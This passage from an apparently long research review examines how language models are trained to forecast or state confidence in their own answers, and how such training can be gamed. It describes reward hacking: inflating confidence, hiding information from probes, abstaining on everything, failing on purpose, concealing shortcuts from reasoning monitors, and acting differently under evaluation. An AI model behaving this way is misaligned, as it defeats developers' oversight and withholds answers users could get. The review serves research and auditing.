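where H is the entropy over the M options. Consistency is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when it is equally likely to pick any of them. For one Qwen model trained and tested on medical questions, the forecast correlated at 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic it was the other way round, at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

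The difference seems to come from how close the test questions were to the training ones. The arithmetic test problems fell between the training problems in difficulty, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology was new. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' forecasts also switched to following consistency. Across all 38,581 test questions, the forecast followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from the training data. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

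#### Why confident errors stay hidden

Suppose a model must choose which of four cities is the capital of Australia. If it gives Canberra a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, its accuracy is 0.97 and its consistency is about 0.88. If it gives Sydney the 97% instead, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is still about 0.88. A forecast that follows consistency will be equally high in both cases.

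The trained forecasts behaved in this way. On the medical questions, the Qwen model's forecast was far too high for many questions it reliably got wrong, and the forecast never went below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options. A floor like this is expected because a model would need some sign that the option it chose was wrong to forecast an accuracy near zero, and with such a sign it could usually have picked another option.

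Yax and colleagues argue that a model may have the same internal signal for a false belief as for a true one, so some errors can't be detected from its internal signals. Their arithmetic result limits this argument, because the forecast did follow accuracy when the model had feedback on similar questions. The remedy is to collect graded answers in every field where confident errors matter, which is expensive and won't help with topics nobody thought to include.

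The method also has the practical drawback that the model can't answer questions while the adjustments are switched on, because the researchers trained it only to forecast. They built a separate forecaster, and someone still has to connect its forecasts to a decision about whether to answer.

In a related experiment, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained image-reading models to predict their accuracy on kinds of task left out of training. Training on a model's own results corrected the overall level of its forecasts (calibration), but the models still couldn't predict which kinds of task would be hard for them (discrimination). As a control, the researchers trained some models on another model's results. Two models trained on a weaker model's results underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 points, and one trained on a stronger model's results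 overestimated its accuracy by 7.6. The training had evidently taught the models an average accuracy rather than how their accuracy varied between kinds of task.

#### Forecasts that go out of date

A forecast learned from old results could become wrong as the model changes, but some evidence suggests that trained self-reports can adjust to the change. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint such as "Hint: A". The labels described the model's behaviour before training, and that behaviour then changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. In similar tests, the figure was 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

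This happened only when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The result is encouraging for training a forecast alongside other skills, but Guo and colleagues did not test forecasts of correctness, and a model can predict what it would answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

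### The confidence a model states

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer and changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

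E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the model's expected reward otherwise, so the best policy is to report the true probability. If p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 0.95 gives 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24. Under the usual reward, both would give 0.6.

The formula still gives the model a reason to get answers right, because honest reporting earns p², which rises with *p*. If the reward were the Brier term alone, honest reporting at p = 0.6 would earn −0.24, and the model could get the maximum score of 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward removes this incentive, and that not every scoring rule does. If the squared error is replaced with the logarithmic score, another rule that favours honest probabilities,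 an honest answer at p = 0.6 earns about −0.07. A deliberate error still earns 0, which by our calculation is the better result until *p* reaches about 0.65.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares the results of training with their reward and with the usual one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and "elsewhere" is the average over six datasets not used in training.

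| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, which is what a model would score if it claimed to be certain of every answer and got 63% right. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

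However, a model that always gave its confidence as 62% would have no calibration error. Its average squared error would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. So most of the improvement in squared error could have come from learning the average, as the image models did. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence because a constant answer can't produce it, but it is still modest. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the words in the answer ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better (0.72), though it did worse on other datasets (0.60).

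The model's stated confidence was also still too high on questions unlike those in its training data. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which lengthened responses on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out the analysis shortened them to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error only to 0.09, while a conventionally trained model asked for the same analysis still had an error of 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried first training the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by another model. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model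 forgot other skills.

A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the correctness-minus-Brier reward but also has the model state how confident it is in its reasoning, as well as in its answer. This seems sensible, since a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

None of this makes a model abstain. The model still answers every question and attaches a confidence score, and the user has to decide what score is high enough. This is sometimes preferable, because a doctor and a quiz player can apply different thresholds to the same model.

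#### Rewards for "I don't know"

The alternative is to give credit for abstaining. The simplest scheme scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so by the threshold rule a model should answer when its chance of being right is above one half. According to *TIAR* (2026), Wei and colleagues had earlier reduced hallucination rates by 19.1% with three-way rewards.

Training doesn't always find that policy. *KARL* (2026) reports that with these fixed rewards, models can start abstaining on nearly everything early in training and never recover. The cause is the way GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so GRPO reinforces the abstentions. Early in training, groups like this, with wrong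 answers and abstentions but no right answers, had the most influence on learning to abstain. Abstaining is the better choice on that question, but the habit can spread to questions the model could have answered. Once all eight samples are abstentions, they score the same, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

One remedy is to make the credit for abstaining depend on the question. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets this credit at 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of success. If *p* = 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. If *p* = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. A fixed credit of 0.5 would also favor answering only when *p* is above 0.5, but the sliding credit doubles the difference in expected credit between the two choices. A further adjustment raises the credit when the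 model abstains too little overall and lowers it when the model abstains too much. The method still depends on a good estimate of *p*.

How large can the credit be before a model gives up on questions it can answer? Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give an approximate rule. If a right answer earns *r*, abstaining earns *b* and the model succeeds with probability *p*, answering should survive training when

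p × r > b

They tested this with a small Qwen model that got 70% of grade-school math problems right when it answered. With r = 1, the rule puts the danger line at a credit of 0.70. They ran similar experiments on logic puzzles and on finding bugs in programs, where the model got the guaranteed credit for making a claim that no test could check. Across all seven conditions, no run above the line ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because training raised the model's success rate before it stopped attempting answers.

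Bottman and Oblomkov count "I don't know" as the dishonest option in the mathematics task, since it earns the same reward whether or not the model can solve the problem. Their choice is a useful reminder that abstention is not always modest. In one of the logic experiments, a probe they had fitted before training could still detect the right verdict after the model had stopped giving it, so training had changed the model's behaviour without removing the knowledge.

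They also suggest avoiding the collapse by rewarding right answers generously until the success rate has risen, then cutting the reward. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. Models trained on the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47% by the end.

### Internal readings as the reward

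The rewards described so far need someone to mark each answer, which is quick for a sum but laborious for an essay with sixty factual claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used probes to do the marking instead. They trained Gemma-3-12B on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

The researchers first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims in Gemma's answers, using web search where needed, and trained four probes to reproduce its judgments. One probe finds the claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When that estimate is high enough, Gemma gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The last two probes score the retraction or correction, and Gemma is trained on that score with reinforcement learning.

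The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations. It describes the whole system at work, with the probes watching and Gemma writing 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim. The total breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model writes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Repairs placed in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
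| Repairs resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

So the trained model keeps only 10 of the 58 points when used without the probes. The untrained model, with the probes and with repairs placed in its text, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, over half the headline figure. Much of the benefit therefore comes from interrupting a model when it is probably wrong, which doesn't require reinforcement learning.

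The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of those and properly retracted another 36%, so it repaired about a third of all its false claims. About one in seven flagged claims was in fact supported, so the system sometimes prompts the model to reconsider something true.

#### Safeguards against pleasing the probe

When a probe provides the reward, a model may learn to increase its reward without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues took several precautions against this. Most importantly, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore don't affect the reward unless its text also changes. The model could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly, so the reward also depends on whether the original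 model judges the text to be legible and on topic.

They then looked for signs that the model had found a shortcut. The easiest would be to make fewer claims, but the trained model made 63.4 per answer and the original 63.6. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time, so the writing hadn't become noticeably vaguer or worse. Most benchmark scores changed by a point or less, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. If training had distorted the signal, the reward probes might have worked less well on the trained model's activations, but they worked about as well as on the original's.

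These checks are good, but one weakness is that Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to accept it too, the model may learn to make it, and the evaluation will count it as true. The researchers reduced this risk by auditing the labels by hand. They also acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade the probe.

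The main attraction is low cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. Choosing the best of 256 candidate repairs by probe also gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10.

### More honest, or only more cautious

A model can become more cautious without gaining better knowledge, even through training unrelated to factual questions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions came from someone who believes they are incapable in one version and capable in the other. The researchers then gave both versions multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option.

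Across five sets of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the "incapable" versions put 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more probability on "I don't know" than their counterparts did. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two versions were almost equally accurate, differing by −1.8 to +2.2 points. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the incapable one chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. It was also 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely to stop trying after being told that its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong.

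Reactions written from a belief of being incapable changed abstention more than those written from a belief of being worthless or unlovable, so gloomy text alone doesn't explain the effect. The difference was fairly small in Gemma, one of the three model families. The models also hadn't simply learned a phrase, since "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 reactions based on the incapable belief and five of those based on the worthless belief.

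Wu and colleagues compared the incapable version with the capable one, so part of the difference may come from the capable version abstaining less than the original model would. They measured the probabilities of fixed replies rather than text the models wrote. They also didn't measure a success signal, so it is unknown whether the training lowered one. The result is still a clear warning for developers who give chatbots a humble personality. If honesty means answering when likely to be right and abstaining otherwise, a model that withholds answers it would have got right has become less honest.

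Of the four kinds of training, rewarding calibrated confidence seems most likely to improve honesty. The model doesn't withhold answers out of caution, and its stated confidence becomes a better indicator of errors. The improvement is moderate on familiar questions, and users should still discount high confidence on unfamiliar ones.

On short factual questions, CASAL also passes, because it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. It would be useful to sort the questions it labels unknown into uncertain and confident errors, as Sadeghi and Becker did for steering. CASAL's labels depend on whether the model's answers are right, so a question the model consistently gets wrong counts as unknown, and the training targets it. But the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that the retrained layer mostly couldn't recognise such mistakes on unfamiliar topics.

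Training a model to forecast its own success doesn't by itself change its answers, so it doesn't make the model more honest or more cautious until someone uses the forecast to decide what the model should do. On questions unlike its training data, the forecast would mostly flag those where the model's answers vary, which people can already find by asking each question several times.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can help or hurt. If the reward is fixed and the model forecasts its own success poorly, the easiest policy to learn is to abstain more often whatever the question. The collapse that *KARL* describes is the extreme form of this. Comparing the trained model's abstentions with random abstention would show whether this has happened.

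Probe rewards are harder to classify. The model wrote 10% fewer false claims without making fewer claims overall, which is a gain in accuracy but doesn't necessarily make it more candid about its mistakes. The retractions are closer to honesty, since the model tells the reader that a specific claim was unreliable. However, it does so only when a probe prompts it, so this honesty depends on the model and probes together and would disappear if a developer released the model without its probes.

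## How training can corrupt the signal, and how to check

A success signal is useful only while it predicts success. Training can weaken that link even when nobody is trying to change the signal, because the model's answers and the signal come from the same weights. Rewarding the signal directly adds another risk, since training may then raise the signal without making the model succeed more often.

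### Drift that nobody intends

Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick one favoured word from a short list, then tested them on 160 prompts. Before training, the favoured word had the highest projection on the value axis in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, this increased to 36.2%. In ordinary sentences containing the favoured word, its projection rose about 25 times as much as those of control words. Ten other models were trained to avoid a word, which then had the lowest projection in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

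Training rewarded picking the word, so a model that has just picked it is more likely to have succeeded at the word task, and the effect isn't corruption there. But the effect carried over to programming, where the word has no bearing on success but still made the models explain their code less. It is unknown whether the code also got worse, but unless the word improved the programs, the models acted more confidently with no better chance of being right.

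Fine-tuning on a benchmark also raised the signal. The researchers trained on 80% of the questions in GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, then measured the average projection over the reference answers to the remaining questions. It rose on the benchmark used for training but not on MATH-500. This rise could be appropriate, since a model that has improved at grade-school mathematics should expect to do better at it. But accuracy would have to rise too, and the paper's main text doesn't compare the two.

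The reference answers are also all correct, so the test can't show whether wrong answers would have gained just as much. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write in the benchmark's style, which makes the reference answers more familiar. The value axis seems to respond to familiarity, since values along it fell when variable names in working code were changed to single letters. An easy control would be to change one number in each reference answer. If the altered answers gained as much as the originals, the model would have become more confident in answers written in that style, right or wrong.

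The evaluation result comes from a different model, a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI systems, and taught it to add type hints to its code only when it recognised an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for the model's original version and compared coding prompts that mentioned Wood Labs with prompts that suggested ordinary use. The original version showed almost no difference, but in the trained version the evaluation prompts scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher at layer 26. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random evaluation prompt outscores a random ordinary-use prompt about 69% of the time.

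Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluation gives it the clearer goal of adding a type hint. A clearer goal may make success more likely, in which case the higher reading would be accurate. They don't report success rates in the two settings, which would help show whether it is. The result comes from one model that researchers built to behave differently under evaluation, but a similar gap could affect anyone who uses such a signal. If a developer sets an abstention threshold using readings from tests, readings in real use might be lower, and the model would abstain far too often.

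The signal can also get worse while the model's accuracy improves. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a signal that predicts whether a model's own answer will be correct. After an edit with MEMIT, a method that writes new facts directly into a model's weights, accuracy on the edited facts rose but the signal's AUROC fell. MEMIT doesn't use gradient descent, so the usual way of training is not the only cause of this problem.

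Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to make a model overconfident, according to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If it always gives A, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%, so the output probability is no longer a good measure of confidence. A probe on the activations might still work, since the model could still represent its doubt internally, but the reward doesn't encourage it to do so.

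The paper also argues that the weight changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so training for both together sacrifices some of each. The conflict may be mild in practice, since Damani and colleagues' model lost only about one point of accuracy when they rewarded both.

### Four ways to earn the reward without more honesty

A developer might deliberately reward the signal to train a model that can predict when it will succeed. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so the model can learn to exploit the reward without planning to. It could raise the probe's reading without succeeding more often, move the information somewhere the probe doesn't measure, abstain whenever it has any doubt, or make its predictions of failure come true by failing on purpose.

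#### A higher reading with no more success

The best evidence comes from studies that reward a model for its own confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on a small Qwen model, using mathematics problems without their correct answers. One rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The other four rewarded certainty, measured in different ways from its next-token probabilities.

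At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on the true answers on three mathematics benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned four settings for each method, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed at around 1,000 training steps.

A simple formula shows why the reward can't correct a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. If it trained fully on one round of majority-vote reward, that probability would become

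p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on the strength of the reward. With k = 2, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. Real training moves in smaller steps, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is right.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding low entropy over the whole response. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

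How a model inflates its measured confidence depends on how the developer measures it. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of each token. Five tokens at 90% each give 0.59, while a careful answer of fifty tokens at 98% each gives 0.36. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy for a model to predict.

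*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, gave the final answer "0" to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its working for the sugar question contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams. Because all its attempts ended in "0", they agreed perfectly and the model got full reward.

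This collapse is more likely with many training problems than with few. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that below a threshold number of problems, the model only becomes surer of its answer to each one. Above the threshold, it converges on the same answer to every problem, so its self-assessed reward approaches 1 while its accuracy falls to chance. Models that were confident enough at the start never collapsed. He et al. likewise found that small training sets prevented the collapse.

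Errors in a reward that a model generates for itself aren't always harmful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can train a model much as true answers do, because the mistakes differ from question to question and don't push the model in one consistent direction. Rewards for certainty push it towards confident answers on every question. A reward based on a success signal would probably act like a reward for certainty, because the model's activations can shift along a single direction on all questions at once.

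It is well established that rewards based on a model's outputs can inflate its confidence. That rewarding an activation-based success signal would do the same is still a prediction, although the favoured-word result shows that training can raise such a reading on text unrelated to success.

#### Information where the probe does not look

Training could also leave the model with a good estimate of its chances but hide it from the probe. Take the two-number activations used earlier, which average (3, 1) before right answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. The probe reads only the first number. Suppose that after training the averages are (3, 1) and (3, 4). The probe now gives the same high reading in both cases, but the second number still separates them, and later layers can use it. The model could go on backtracking when it is likely to fail, while the developer's probe predicts success.

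No study covered here has shown that training corrupts a success signal. The closest work trains models against other kinds of detectors. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) finds that such training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. The detector responded mostly to whether a reply was true, but it also relied partly on incidental features, and a person could use these to construct a misleading example by hand. Training that samples many thousands of replies may well find such examples too. However, Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma using probes and found that the probes still worked about as well on the trained model, though they took precautions against evasion and their training was fairly short.

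Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a parallel case in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning, rather than on its activations. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward-seeking shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention them less often.

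That run shows that when training puts pressure on a sign of a problem, the sign can fade while the problem grows. The sign was the model's mentions of shortcuts rather than expressions of doubt about its answers. Because the pressure acted on text, the run is no evidence that models can rearrange their activations to avoid a probe.

#### Abstaining on everything doubtful

A model can improve its forecasting score by abstaining on questions that are hard to forecast. Suppose it answers 100 questions, half with a 95% chance of being right and half with a 60% chance, and forecasts those chances correctly. If the chance of being right is p, the expected squared error of a correct forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first half and 0.24 for the second, or about 0.14 on average. If the model abstains on the second half, the average falls to 0.0475, even though its forecasts are no better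 and it has given up 30 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones.

Models that earn a fixed reward for "I don't know" can collapse into blanket abstention, as *KARL* describes. No one has tested whether rewarding an internal reading would have the same result. It would depend on the reward for abstaining. If abstentions are left out of the average, as in the example, the model has a strong incentive to abstain.

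In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the user states an accuracy target, and the model should abstain often enough to reach it on the questions it answers. A model could meet almost any target by answering only the few easiest questions, but varying the target can test whether it is using its forecast of success. If the user lowers the target from 90% to 60%, a model that uses its forecast should answer more questions, while one that abstains out of habit will hardly change. The paper reports that earlier attempts failed to make one model distinguish between targets, and that its own method is the first to succeed.

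#### Failing on purpose

Suppose that the reward depends only on the accuracy of the forecast:

R = −(q − correct)²

Here *q* is the forecast, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), or −0.24 when p = 0.6. But the model also chooses the answer. If it names Paris as the capital of Australia and forecasts 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. A right answer with a forecast of 1 also earns 0, so this reward doesn't distinguish between always being right and always being wrong. On a hard question, the model can easily make sure it is wrong, but not that it is right. The incentive to answer wrongly on purpose is greatest at p = 0.5, where an honest model's expected reward is 0.25 below the maximum.

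The reward for correctness that Damani and colleagues add removes this incentive, but only if it is large enough. If a right answer earns a bonus of λ, an honest forecaster can expect

λp − p(1 − p) = p(p − (1 − λ))

Deliberate failure still earns 0, so it scores better than an honest attempt whenever *p* is below 1 − λ. With a bonus λ of 0.5, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success earns −0.04 on average, so the model would do better to fail. With a bonus of 1, which Damani and colleagues used, an honest attempt earns *p*² on average, so deliberate failure never scores better. A developer who shrinks the bonus to put more weight on calibration could restore the incentive to fail without noticing.

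With the logarithmic score, no fixed bonus for success completely removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because the logarithmic penalty for surprise has no upper limit. With a bonus of 1, a model scores higher by failing whenever its chance of success is below about 0.65. Doubling the bonus to 2 lowers that threshold only to about 0.31.

No study here shows a model failing on purpose to make a forecast come true. The closest case is *ConfClip* (2025), which multiplies the reward by the model's confidence, *s*, so that a right answer gets +*s* and a wrong one −*s*. Training compares several attempts at the same question. If two attempts are both wrong, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, their rewards are −0.9 and −0.3. The second is above the average of −0.6, so training reinforces it. According to the paper, models then tend towards wrong answers with low confidence. *ConfClip* limits the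 range of the reward to prevent this. This is not quite sabotage, because a right answer would have got a higher reward than either wrong one, but when every attempt is wrong, training has no right answer to reinforce.

### Defences and their gaps

Some defences score forecasts against a target the model can't change. Yax and colleagues used the original model's accuracy, which they had calculated beforehand. The model they were training couldn't lower that accuracy, so it couldn't improve its score by failing on purpose. However, a fixed target goes out of date if the model also gets better at answering questions during training.

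A model can't bring about outside events by answering badly, so forecasts of those events avoid the problem. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules for training models to predict real-world events. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The model trained with the logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error, and the one trained with the Brier score had the highest AUROC. So the logarithmic rule can be a good choice for forecasting outside events, even though it is risky for forecasts about a model's own answers.

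A proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score for reporting its true confidence, but doesn't guarantee that training will teach it to do so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, before such training, models' stated confidence was concentrated on a few high values. A model that almost never gives 30% as its confidence has almost no chance to learn when 30% is right. Training lowered the calibration error by changing which of its usual values the model gave, but did not improve AUROC. Damani and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69, so this failure isn't inevitable. It may depend on how varied the stated confidence is before training.

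Training can reinforce a model's misreading of the confidence scale. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reported a confidence of about 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The paper's explanation is that the model had read a scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10, so its "10" meant complete certainty. With a squared penalty, a forecast of 10% is penalized less on average than one of 100% whenever the chance of being right is below 55%, so the reward would have reinforced the mistake on hard questions. Someone looking only at the average confidence would have concluded that the model was very unsure of its answers.

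Another proposal, from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on practical lessons from reinforcement learning, is to reward good behaviour only when the answer is correct. The book describes a run that added together separate rewards for correctness and for various behaviours. By step 1,302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The proposal would stop a model from gaining any reward by failing on purpose, but it is a poor way to train a forecast. If a model that states confidence *q* receives a reward of *q* only when its answer is right, its expected reward is *pq*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. This is highest at *q* = 1 whatever *p* is, so the model would learn to state full confidence in every answer. Training a forecast requires a penalty for confident mistakes, so correctness should be an additional reward and not a condition for the others.

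The main defence against hidden information is to keep the model's activations out of the reward. Prasad and colleagues did this with a frozen copy of the original model. They also point out that the same probes can monitor the trained model directly because both models started from the same weights. That reason weakens as training continues.

A developer can also hold back some probes, trained on other questions or layers, and never use them for reward. If the rewarded probe's reading rises and the others' readings don't, training has probably exploited that one probe. This check becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who discards every run that a held-out probe flags and retrains until one passes is selecting for models whose problems that probe can't detect.

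When rewards are based on agreement, it helps to use a rephrased version of each question alongside the original. One variant of *Co-rewarding* (2025) does this, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. This should catch answers that depend on incidental wording, but presumably not a model that answers "0" to everything, because its answers would match however the question was phrased.

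The most reliable protection is a check that doesn't come from the model. He et al. recommend tasks where verifying an answer is much easier than finding one, such as running a program against its tests or checking a formal proof. Factual questions rarely have such a check, so developers need graded answers for at least a sample of them.

### An audit before and after training

Each kind of gaming looks like success on at least one measurement, so an audit has to compare four things on the same questions before and after training: the internal signal, the model's stated confidence, its behaviour, and its true accuracy. The audit must measure the signal with both the original probe, keeping its weights unchanged, and a new probe trained on the trained model's activations. The table shows the pattern expected for each outcome.

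| What training did | Average signal | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, new probe | Coverage | Accuracy with no option to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model more honest | Moves with accuracy | Same or higher | Same or higher | Falls mainly on wrong answers | Same or higher |
| Inflated the signal | Rises | Same or lower | Same or lower | Same or higher | Same or lower |
| Moved the information | Usually rises | Lower | Same | Any | Same |
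| Taught blanket abstention | Any | Same | Same | Falls on right and wrong answers alike | Same |
| Taught failing on purpose | Falls | Higher | Higher | Same | Lower |

Failing on purpose is the hardest case to detect, because the signal then predicts outcomes very well and only the model's accuracy reveals the problem. Comparing the original probe with a new one is most useful when the original gets worse. If the new probe does as well as the original used to, the information is still in the model but has moved, which may be harmless. If the new probe also fails, the model has either lost the information or stored it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

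In practice, the audit could run as follows.

1. Before training, choose questions with known answers, including some on subjects that training won't cover. Record the answers, stated confidence and activations, with and without an option to abstain.
2. Train a second copy of the model in the same way but without the reward on the signal. Google's comparison run served this purpose, and without it there is no way to tell the effect of the reward from the effect of further training.
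3. After training, repeat every measurement on both copies. Labels from before training won't do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that teaching a model to predict its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the right comparison is with what the model does now.
4. Report AUROC as well as calibration error, for the signal and for stated confidence, and look at the whole range of values the model states.
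5. Ask the same questions with and without a request for a forecast. If accuracy falls when the model has to forecast, it may be failing on purpose.
6. Repeat a sample of questions with every hint of an evaluation removed, since the signal may be higher when the model recognises a test.

The audit should also cover behaviour unrelated to confidence. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to change one kind of behaviour at a time and measured the effects on others across 17 datasets. Reasoning scores hardly changed, but steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right. In one setting it also made Llama more likely to answer harmful requests. They studied steering, not training, but training probably has similar side effects, so stable benchmark scores are weak evidence that other behaviour hasn't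 changed.

Small audits will miss small changes. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for one measurement and 2.2 for the difference between two independent ones, so a drop of three or four points could be chance. Using the same questions both times reduces the standard error of the difference, because most of them will have the same result before and after. Confident errors need a separate sample because they may be only a small share of the questions, and a model could get worse at detecting them while its overall AUROC stays the same.
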